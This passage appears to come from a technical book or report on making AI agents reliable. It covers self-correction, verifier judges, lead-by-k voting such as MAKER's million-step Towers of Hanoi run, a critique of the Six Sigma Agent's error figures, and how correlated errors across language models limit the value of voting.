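*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) raised a more basic objection to having models check their own work. When models reviewed their answers to reasoning questions without being told whether the answers were right, accuracy generally fell, because they changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, and an agent doesn't have that information when it is working on a real task. A model may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge needed to answer the question correctly.

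That study tested models that are now old. Three common responses to it are giving the judge a fresh context, giving it tools, and training it to judge.

A fresh context keeps the agent's own arguments away from the judge, but the evidence that this is enough is weak. Kang and colleagues tried untrained judges in seven further combinations of model, benchmark and harness, always with the same model as agent and judge. Average success never fell, and it rose by up to 5.6 points. With the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, it rose from 50.9% to 56.2%. But these judges only had to choose among actions that the model had already proposed. In *CAST*, success fell when GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B had to criticise a single action, even though they were different models from the agent.

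There is better support for giving the judge tools. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that judges finished runs by agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that leaves out the agent's plans. If these don't settle the question, it looks at earlier screenshots, and after that it can inspect the machine, for example by running a command to see whether a file exists. When the researchers repeat a verification, they allow the verifier only to read from the machine, so that one check can't alter what the next one finds.

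Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the desktop tasks as the agent and had a success rate of 83.1% as the verifier. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that checking is easier than doing. The comparison somewhat favors the verifier, which only has to answer yes or no. If 55.9% of the runs it judged were successful, it could be right 55.9% of the time by always answering yes.

Rahman and colleagues' runs also suggest that feedback from the environment matters more than noticing a mistake. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of SWE-bench runs, where failing tests often expose errors, but in only 19% of Terminal-Bench runs. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so tests may not explain the whole gap. Acknowledging the mistake made almost no difference on either benchmark. Agents recovered in 76% of SWE-bench runs whether or not they acknowledged it, and in 18% of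 Terminal-Bench runs when they did and 16% when they didn't. This agrees with Huang and colleagues, since test results and command output are outside feedback.

Training poses a stronger challenge to their finding, because a trained judge can work without new feedback. Training may also help a model correct itself, since the thinking models in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* often recovered from errors in their own reasoning. But the judges still needed outside feedback during training. Scout learned from labels that people had checked, the critics in *CAST* from models that could see correct action sequences, and the trained TMAX-9B judge from GPT-5.6 Sol. The benefit of training may not carry over to different work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder benchmark for TMAX-9B, the agent scored 26.6% with the trained judge, 27.3% with the untrained one, and 21.7% without a judge.

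## Dividing a task into small steps and voting on each

A judge must be able to recognise a good step. Voting on repeated answers to the same question needs no judge, but the model must give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

MAKER, a system from the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, uses voting at every step of a task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how MAKER completed a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake.

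### How MAKER decides a step

The puzzle, Towers of Hanoi, has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to the third peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves.

In MAKER, each model call makes a single move. Its prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it. For each step, the harness works as follows:

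1. It sends the prompt to the model and receives an answer.
2. If the answer is too long or in the wrong format, the harness discards it and asks again.
3. Otherwise the answer counts as one vote. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly.
4. Once an answer has k more votes than any other, the harness accepts it and puts the new position into the prompt for the next step.

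The prompt never contains earlier reasoning or rejected answers, so a mistake that loses the vote cannot affect later steps. This removes the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

### The chance that the right answer wins

Let p be the chance that a single vote is right. Assume that votes are independent and that all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case.

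Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins. As a probability, this is

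1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds are 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. When there is only one rival answer, p has to be above one half, because below that a larger k makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If the wrong votes are spread over several answers, the right answer can win with a smaller share of the votes.

A task of s steps succeeds if the right answer wins every vote, which has the probability

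(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

To reach a chosen success rate t, the harness needs the smallest whole number k that is at least

ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

For a long task, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. At p = 0.99, a 95% chance of success requires a lead of 3 votes for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 6 for a billion.

The number of votes needed depends on how quickly the right answer pulls ahead. Each vote adds one to its lead with probability p and subtracts one with probability 1 − p, so the lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average. When errors are rare enough for the right answer to win almost every time, reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. A task of s steps needs about sk/(2p − 1) votes, and because k grows with ln s, the total grows as s ln s.

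For a task of a million steps, the formulas give these results:

| Chance that one vote is right | Required lead | Average votes per step | Chance that all steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 2.0 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 3 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 99% |
| 90% | 7 | 8.8 | 81% |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 98% |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 96% |

Raising the required lead by one vote at each step can change a long task from likely to fail to almost certain to succeed. If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, a lead of 3 leaves about one wrong step in a million, and a lead of 4 leaves about one in a hundred million.

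Lead-by-k voting also uses fewer votes because it stops early on easy steps. At p = 0.9, it averages ten votes per step for a success rate above 95%, while a majority vote with a fixed number of samples would need 29 at every step.

The migration agent from the earlier sections could use the same method to convert its 20,000 customer records. If each conversion were right 99% of the time, a single pass would leave about 200 wrong records. With a lead of 3, there would be a 98% chance that every record was right, and the job would take about 61,000 calls. That result holds only if the errors are independent.

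### Why longer subtasks cost more

The harness could instead request m steps in each call and vote on the whole batch. A batch is right only if every step is right, which has probability p^m. At p = 0.99 and m = 100, this is 37%. The other 63% of batches contain mistakes in different places, so few of them match.

Meyerson and colleagues simplify this by letting the right batch compete with one rival that contains a single error, which has probability (1 − p)p^(m−1). The right batch is still p/(1 − p) times as likely as the rival, so a given lead is as trustworthy as before. But only a share p^(m−1) of the samples support either of them, and the rest are wasted. The total cost is therefore about

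csk / (p^(m−1)(2p − 1))

where c is the cost of generating one step. Compared with one step per call, the cost rises by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.99, this is 1.1 for batches of 10 steps, 2.7 for 100 and about 23,000 for 1,000. The harness makes fewer decisions with larger batches, so it can use a slightly smaller k, but for a million steps this saves only about a quarter of the cost.

The formula leaves out the cost of processing the prompt, which a one-step design incurs again for every vote. At p = 0.999, batches of ten steps waste less than 1% of the samples and need only a tenth as many prompts. They could well be cheaper than single steps, unless the longer answers made the model less accurate. The calculation argues strongly against very long batches, but it doesn't show that one step is always the best size.

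### Choosing a model for the million-move run

In an earlier test at Apple, models had to solve the puzzle in one go. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that even reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, which require 255 moves. Meyerson and colleagues chose 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

The researchers first measured the error rates of several models on a random sample of steps. The rates barely changed as the number of disks grew, and small models without extended reasoning did about as well as reasoning models. They then used the cost formula to project the price of a full run with a 95% chance of success.

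Of the proprietary models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost, although gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors. The researchers estimate that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. The open model gpt-oss-20B had an even lower projected cost, but they found its provider's service less reliable. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it made no errors, because it would have had to answer every step at least once.

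The model that is cheapest per call can cost more overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that model A costs 1 cent per call and is right 65% of the time, while model B costs 3 cents and is right 99.8% of the time. For a 95% chance of completing a million steps, A needs a lead of 28 votes, which takes about 93 votes per step and costs 93 cents. B needs a lead of 3, which takes about three votes and costs 9 cents. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest a shortcut, which is to pick the model with the lowest ratio of cost to accuracy. Here that would mean picking A, because the ratio doesn't reflect how quickly the number of votes rises as accuracy falls toward 50%.

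The researchers set k to 3, which is enough for 95% success if the error rate is below about 0.36%. To check whether errors were independent, they ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step went wrong in both runs. This is limited evidence of independence because, at roughly one error per thousand steps, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if each error had a 5% chance of recurring, the two runs would usually have none in common.

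### The run and its hardest step

MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps ended after the minimum of three votes, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially with each round of voting. The run would also have succeeded under a simpler rule that accepted the first answer to get three votes.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The previous call had moved disk 1, so the strategy required the only legal move of another disk. This meant moving disk 2 from the top of the third peg onto disk 13. In the two competing wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk of the third peg for the top one and moved disk 13 to that peg.

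The two wrong answers proposed the same move but gave different positions afterwards, one with disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and the other with it on top. Because the harness compared positions as well as moves, it counted these votes separately. If it had compared only the moves, the right answer would have been at most two votes ahead when the harness accepted it. The right answer's lead kept growing with additional samples, but the step shows that the margin can depend heavily on how a matching answer is defined.

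Both wrong answers broke the rule against putting a larger disk on a smaller one, and a few lines of code would have rejected them. MAKER's harness checked only the length and format of each answer, so it counted both as votes.

### Discarding suspicious answers

MAKER discards an answer if it runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. They suspected that a long or malformed answer often meant the model had become confused early on.

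For example, in a discarded answer from step 539,011, the model tried to move disk 2 although disk 1 lay on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves when, under the strategy, there should have been one. It kept rechecking the rules and the position until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens without finishing its answer. The shortest answers in the first round of voting took 256 tokens.

To measure the effect of discarding long answers, the researchers allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens in the first two rounds of voting. Roughly one in a thousand answers shorter than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in ten longer answers. However, the longer answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate.

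Discarding answers had a larger effect on repeated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps in the whole run. The actual number was much higher when the harness accepted long answers and used a program to repair bad formatting. It fell when the harness discarded malformed answers, and a lower length limit reduced it further. In this run, the repaired answers brought in errors that tended to occur together, although repairing answers avoids the expense of generating new ones.

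Discarding answers also raises the expected cost by a factor of 1/v, where v is the share of answers that are valid. But if the remaining answers are more accurate, the total cost can still fall because each step needs fewer votes. Suppose a rule discards 5% of the answers and raises the accuracy of the rest from 99% to 99.8%. For 95% success over a million steps, the required lead falls from 4 to 3, and the average number of calls per step, including discarded ones, falls from 4.1 to 3.2.

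The length limit works well in this puzzle because every move requires about the same amount of thought. In the migration, a long answer could mean that the model was confused or that the record was unusually complicated. For complicated records, a strict limit might discard careful answers and keep hasty ones.

### What the researchers supplied

The run tested whether a model could carry out a plan that the researchers provided. Every prompt contained the same strategy, which was to move disk 1 clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. Cognizant describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves planning to future work.

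They also fixed the division into steps in advance. Each step needed only the current position and the previous move, so the harness could safely remove all other history. An agent repairing software, however, may need to remember why it rejected an idea fifty steps earlier, and nobody may know in advance which details will matter.

Every move had a single right answer in a fixed format, so the harness could count votes by comparing text. The researchers knew the right answer at every step, which made it easy to measure p and choose k. For most real tasks, someone would have to label a sample of steps by hand to measure p. Those steps would have to resemble the rest of the task, because the calculation depends on p staying about the same throughout. Pushkin and Abbé found that lead-by-3 voting fails on Checkers Jumping, where a few moves are much harder than the others.

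Time can also be a constraint. The votes for one step can run in parallel, but each step needs the result of the one before it. At two seconds per step, a million dependent steps would take 23 days. The migration would avoid most of this delay because its records don't depend on one another.

Meyerson and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to let models divide the task themselves. The system multiplied large numbers by repeatedly splitting each problem into two simpler ones and giving a rule for combining the results. Because a problem can be split in many reasonable ways, the harness could not look for exact matches. Instead, it generated several proposals and had other model calls vote for one. With gpt-4.1-mini in every role, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers at the highest settings of k, and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This goes further than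 following a supplied plan, although multiplication has one right answer and a well-known method.

### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent*, by Patel, Surendira and colleagues at Lyzr (2026), proposes a similar design for office work. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities, and the paper reports an error rate exactly at that limit.

A model divides a request into small actions and records which ones depend on others. The harness runs each action five times, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. Models may word the same answer differently, so software converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups answers with similar numbers. If the largest group contains at least 60% of the answers, a model picks the best answer in it. Otherwise the harness collects four more answers at a time, up to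 13 in total.

Grouping answers by meaning counts "$5M" and "$5,000,000" as the same answer, but it may also group together two amounts that differ by one digit. The model that makes the final choice then has to detect the difference.

In one example, the system compared an invoice for $47,832.15 with a contract. It divided the work into eight actions, and the samples agreed on each of the first six. On the seventh, one of five samples added a column incorrectly. The system found an overcharge of $234.18. In another example, the samples disagreed about a clause in a 47-page software licence. After 13 samples, a majority of nine to four identified an exception that removed the limit on liability for gross negligence.

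These examples suggest that the design can work on documents, but the headline error rates are not measurements. The paper's appendix says that the defect figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". With n votes and an error rate p, the formula for an odd n adds up the chances that more than half of the votes are wrong:

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), for i from (n + 1)/2 to n

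It assumes that errors are independent. For five votes with a 5% error rate, it gives 0.116%, close to the paper's 0.11%. The other figures don't match their own formula:

| Votes per action | Defects per million in the paper | Defects per million from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,160 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The system also rarely takes 13 votes. As the rule is written, three matching answers out of five end the vote, so a wrong answer with three votes is accepted without extra samples. In the examples, the system is stricter and takes extra samples after votes of 3 to 2 and even 4 to 1. If the harness took more samples after every 3 to 2 vote but accepted 4 to 1, about 30 wrong answers per million could still be accepted in the first five votes.

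Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 actions without an error. The paper doesn't report how many actions the researchers tested, and the workflows in its experiments contained only six to eight actions each. The paper lists success on whole workflows among its measures but reports only error rates per action.

Patel and colleagues report some figures that appear to come from running the system. It needed extra samples for 8% of the actions in financial documents, 12% in customer support and 14% in contracts. If each sample had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, two or more of five samples would be wrong in only about 2% of actions. The higher reported rates suggest that errors were more common or more clustered than this calculation assumes, or that the software put equivalent answers into different groups.

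They also report how strongly errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the samples always fail together. The value was 0.42 for repeated samples from one model, 0.18 when the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) varied, and 0.08 across model families. The paper's own formula for correlated errors is

(1 − ρ)P + ρp

where ρ is the correlation and P is the error rate of the vote if errors were independent. With 13 votes, p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.08, it gives about 4,000 defects per million. That is still about 12 times better than a single small model, but the paper claims an improvement of 14,700 times.

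Patel and colleagues made an algebraic mistake in concluding that the system could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99. Their expression gives one minus the correct value. Solving the formula correctly for 13 votes gives a limit of about 0.00005, far below any correlation they report.

### Dividing and voting on ordinary work

Dividing a document task can help even without a vote on each step. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a case in which an expert split up a task based on a table of investors. Separate agents extracted and calculated the results for each investor, and ordinary software coordinated the agents. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, while the cost rose 16%. The undivided version was a strong baseline because it already took the most common of several complete answers.

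The same division raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 26.1 to 36.1 but GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6. GPT-4o may not have been able to do the smaller pieces reliably either. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* explains such results as a trade-off in which each agent has less to read, but information can get lost when one agent passes its work to another. On short reasoning questions there is little reading to save, and voting on complete answers did better than six frameworks that divide the work automatically, often at less than a tenth of the cost.

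Voting on individual actions has produced mixed results on websites. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had gpt-oss-120b propose several actions at each step, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A model grouped actions that meant the same thing, and the harness carried out the most common one. They tested 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, which usually take 8 to 12 steps, and 300 from Online-Mind2Web, which average 17:

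| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite: success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, the agent completed about seven more tasks when it used ten times as many tokens. Voting made the agent worse on Online-Mind2Web. Lee and colleagues ran these tests only once and used a model to grade them, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but success fell with every increase in the number of proposals.

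They think the likely cause is that similar actions split the vote. On a website, an agent can often reach the same page through a menu, a link or the search box. If three good actions receive two votes each, a bad action with three votes wins. In MAKER's hardest step, a split between wrong answers helped the right one. The puzzle also allowed only one right move at each step, whereas a website can allow several. Unlike MAKER, the web agent kept a history of its actions, and its harness took a fixed number of votes instead of collecting votes until one answer had a sufficient lead.

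Having a model choose among the proposals worked better than counting votes. With five proposals per step, a single choice raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4% and used about 8% more tokens. Taking a majority vote among ten choices raised it to 30.7%. On WebArena-Lite, a single choice made almost no difference, and a majority vote among ten raised success from 42.4% to 44.6%. Using 20 choices lowered success on both benchmarks.

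The choosing model sometimes made results worse by overruling an action shared by nearly all the proposals. Lee and colleagues therefore developed CATTS, which consults that model only when the vote is close. CATTS improved on majority voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens than taking the same number of samples at every step. The Six Sigma Agent also used disagreement as a warning. When its samples split three to two over the severity of a reported security flaw, further samples settled on "Critical", but the close vote still prompted a human review.

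## When repeated answers share the same error

When a model's most common answer to a step is wrong, adding votes makes the result worse. Samples or agents that share an error disagree little or not at all, so the harness gets no warning.

Suppose a model gets one step right 45% of the time and all its wrong answers are the same. Under the formula for lead-by-k voting, the right answer has a 35% chance of winning with a lead of 3, and a 12% chance with a lead of 10. With a lead of 3, the agent therefore has at most a 35% chance of finishing the task, even if every other step is certain to succeed. With five such steps, the chance falls to 0.6%, compared with 1.8% if the harness takes the first answer each time. A longer task needs a larger lead to keep its easy steps reliable, but a larger lead also makes hard steps like these more likely to fail.

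*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a judge that repeated its errors. GPT-OSS-120B decided nine times whether a coding agent's work met each requirement, and it was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the requirements. On those requirements, a single verdict was correct 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5% and a majority of seven 2.4%. A majority of all nine was never correct, but only because the same nine verdicts were used to select this group. The 10.5% is more informative, because it would have been much closer to half if the judge had merely been undecided.

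Majority voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), two small models answered 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other, but average accuracy rose by three to four points because accuracy rose sharply on a few problems. This tradeoff may be acceptable for separate questions, but not for a long task in which every step has to be right.

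### Hard moves in Checkers Jumping

Pushkin and Abbé found that on the few hard moves of Checkers Jumping, the models usually choose the right move but write the resulting position incorrectly. o4-mini tends to leave one piece out of a long row of red pieces, while GPT-5.2 tends to add an extra blue one. In 100 tries at one of GPT-5.2's hardest moves, the model named the right move every time but gave two different positions. This is the worst case for voting because the wrong answers are all the same.

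Their method, LEAD, adds short forecasts to voting. For each move, the harness works as follows:

1. It asks the model for the next move and position several times, in separate calls. The number of calls normally equals n, the number of pieces on each side.
2. If all the answers agree, it accepts them and goes on to the next move. Pushkin and Abbé call this the fast path.
3. If they disagree, it asks for forecasts of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the position before it. It discards any forecast that contradicts a move already made and asks for another.
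4. Each forecast casts one vote for the current move and its resulting position. The harness collects forecasts until one answer leads by three votes.

When a forecast starts one move earlier, the model writes out a correct move before it reaches the hard one. Pushkin and Abbé found that a correct first move makes the rest of a forecast more accurate, especially for GPT-5.2. This is the reverse of the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed. A model may also notice that a wrong position leads to a contradiction a few moves later. Forecasts slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy moves, but LEAD requests them only when the first answers disagree.

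The table shows how often each method solved the puzzle in 50 runs:

| Model | n | One answer per move | Lead-by-3 voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
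| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle at n = 15 but almost always solved the longer one at n = 16. A few hard positions at n = 15 can explain this, but length alone can't. LEAD did much better than voting in most cases where voting failed. It did worse than voting for Qwen at n = 14, although Pushkin and Abbé describe it as consistently better.

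The fast path also accepts a unanimous error. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, 17 answers will all repeat it 17% of the time, and LEAD will then not request a forecast. Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first answers to 70 for GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and Qwen at n = 16 because of such false agreement. With 70 answers, the chance falls to 0.06%. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, all 70 will still agree on it about half the time.

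LEAD also uses a lot of tokens. With o4-mini at n = 13, it used about 7 million tokens per puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for lead-by-3 voting. With GPT-5.2, it used 8.9 million at n = 16 and 43.5 million at n = 17.

A simple length check could have caught many of these errors, because the board always has 2n + 1 cells and a position with a missing or extra piece has the wrong length. Pushkin and Abbé wanted to study what models can do without tools, but a working harness could reject such positions before counting votes.

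The hard moves differed largely from model to model, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models. Suppose one model gets a move right 20% of the time and two others get it right 99% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of the three is right 98% of the time, whereas a majority of three votes from the first model is right only 10% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé compared where the models' errors fell but did not report a run with mixed models.

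### What correlated votes are worth

Votes can lose most of their value even when they don't always fail together. Let c be the correlation between whether one vote is right and whether another is. If each of k votes is right with probability p, the share of right votes has the variance

p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

For independent votes, c is 0 and the variance is p(1 − p) divided by the number of votes. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this to find how many independent votes would have the same variance as k correlated ones:

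k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

With c = 0.44, ten votes are worth 2.0 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 2.2. No number of votes can be worth more than 1/c, or about 2.3.

A correlation this high can arise simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model is right 29 times in 30 on nine-tenths of the questions, and 3 times in 10 on the rest. Its average accuracy is 90% and the correlation between its votes is 0.44. If the harness takes ten votes and settles ties with a coin toss, accuracy rises only to 91%, because voting removes nearly all the errors on the easy questions but adds errors on the hard ones. Ten independent votes, each with a 90% chance of being right, would reach 99.9%.

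The effective number of votes measures how much the average of the votes varies. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes averaged errors and is exact only under certain conditions. The effective number does not determine the accuracy of a majority vote, so two groups with the same effective number can have different accuracy.

A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 students sampled answers 50 times per question. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results on graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that some of the agreement came from the options' positions. The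 students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but in a small repeat with fixed versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent and no more accurate.

### Shared errors across programs and models

Software engineers had already tested whether people working separately make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system takes a vote on their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 versions written by students at two universities. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random inputs, and the researchers compared their results with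 those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and all succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the results differ. Programs from different universities also shared faults.

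Voting among three programs would still have cut the failure rate roughly twentyfold. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a single program failed on an average of about 700 inputs per million, while at least two programs in a random group of three failed together on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, that second figure would have been about one, more than thirty times lower. Knight and Leveson limited their result to this one application and did not conclude that the method never works. Language models have since made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed experiments with the idea.

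For language models, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would explain. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. The researchers therefore compare the observed agreement, o, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, e:

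(o − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and guessed evenly among the wrong options, they would agree 65% of the time. If they agree 80% of the time, the measure is 0.42. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models shared more errors. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed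 a connection. Models sold under different names may therefore not be independent.

Similarity between models can also bias a judge. When Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers without an answer key, each gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form. A judge may therefore accept errors it shares with an agent, even if the two models come from different developers. These results are correlations, and the study tested answers to single questions, not agents carrying out tasks.

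The growing similarity in models' errors seems to conflict with the Checkers Jumping results, where the hard moves differed between models. The kind of error may explain the difference. Models trained on similar text may share a misconception about science, but miscopying a row of pieces may depend on details particular to each model. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Newer measurements confirm that models from different developers make heavily overlapping errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority was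 right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while a simulation with independent votes predicted 94% for the majority. On three other datasets, the best model beat the majority by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

These comparisons somewhat favour the single model, because Kohli used the correct answers to pick the best one. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so nine models that share a minority reading of an ambiguous sentence may not have made a mistake in the ordinary sense.

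In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the models collectively know the answers.

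A group of judges can be useful even when its effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check labels for products sold online. They were worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the group did better than any single judge in it.

### Testing for shared errors before voting

A designer can estimate the benefit of voting from two calls per example. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) considers yes-or-no decisions whose correct answers are known. The designer runs the model twice on each example and counts how often both answers, only one or neither is right. If pairs with one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none, taking three votes is certain to raise average accuracy. Otherwise, voting may or may not help.

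In this invented example, two models each answer 92.5% of 1,000 examples correctly:

| Model | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Accuracy with three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 880 | 90 | 30 | 93.4% to 96.6% |
| B | 900 | 50 | 50 | 91.7% to 94.9% |

The ranges come from Liu's formulas, which cover every way the model's accuracy could vary between examples and still produce these counts. Model A will gain from voting, but B might lose. If every example were equally hard, three votes would reach 98.4% accuracy for both. The formulas assume the counts are exact, so a tester with a small sample also has to allow for chance. They also assume that repeated calls on the same example are independent.

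Liu shows that with unlimited votes, accuracy approaches the share of examples that the model gets right more than half the time. The tester should therefore look for steps where the most common answer is wrong, which takes more than two samples per step. Rare hard steps are difficult to rule out by random sampling. As with repeated attempts, if 299 random steps include no hard one, the tester can claim only that the rate of hard steps is below 1%, and a 1,000-step task could still contain several. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 labelled steps. It makes more sense to include steps that are likely to be hard, such as long rows of identical pieces or records with missing fields.

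Before combining different models, the tester also needs to know whether they give the same wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples two models several times on each question and compares every answer from one with every answer from the other. It divides the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number of pairs with at least one wrong answer. Suppose each model answers five times. The first gives a particular wrong answer twice, the second gives it once, and all the other answers are right. Of the 25 pairs, 2 share the error and 13 contain at least one wrong answer, so the result is 2/13, or about 15%. Unlike a correlation based only on whether each answer is right or wrong, this measure shows whether the models' wrong votes would go to the same answer.

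Kohli recommends caution when the effective number of votes is less than half the actual number. Whether a group meets that threshold depends on its size. With a correlation of 0.39, three models pass and nine fail, even though the nine provide slightly more effective votes. A more direct test is to compare the group's accuracy with that of its best member on labelled examples.

### What mixing models, prompts and information has gained

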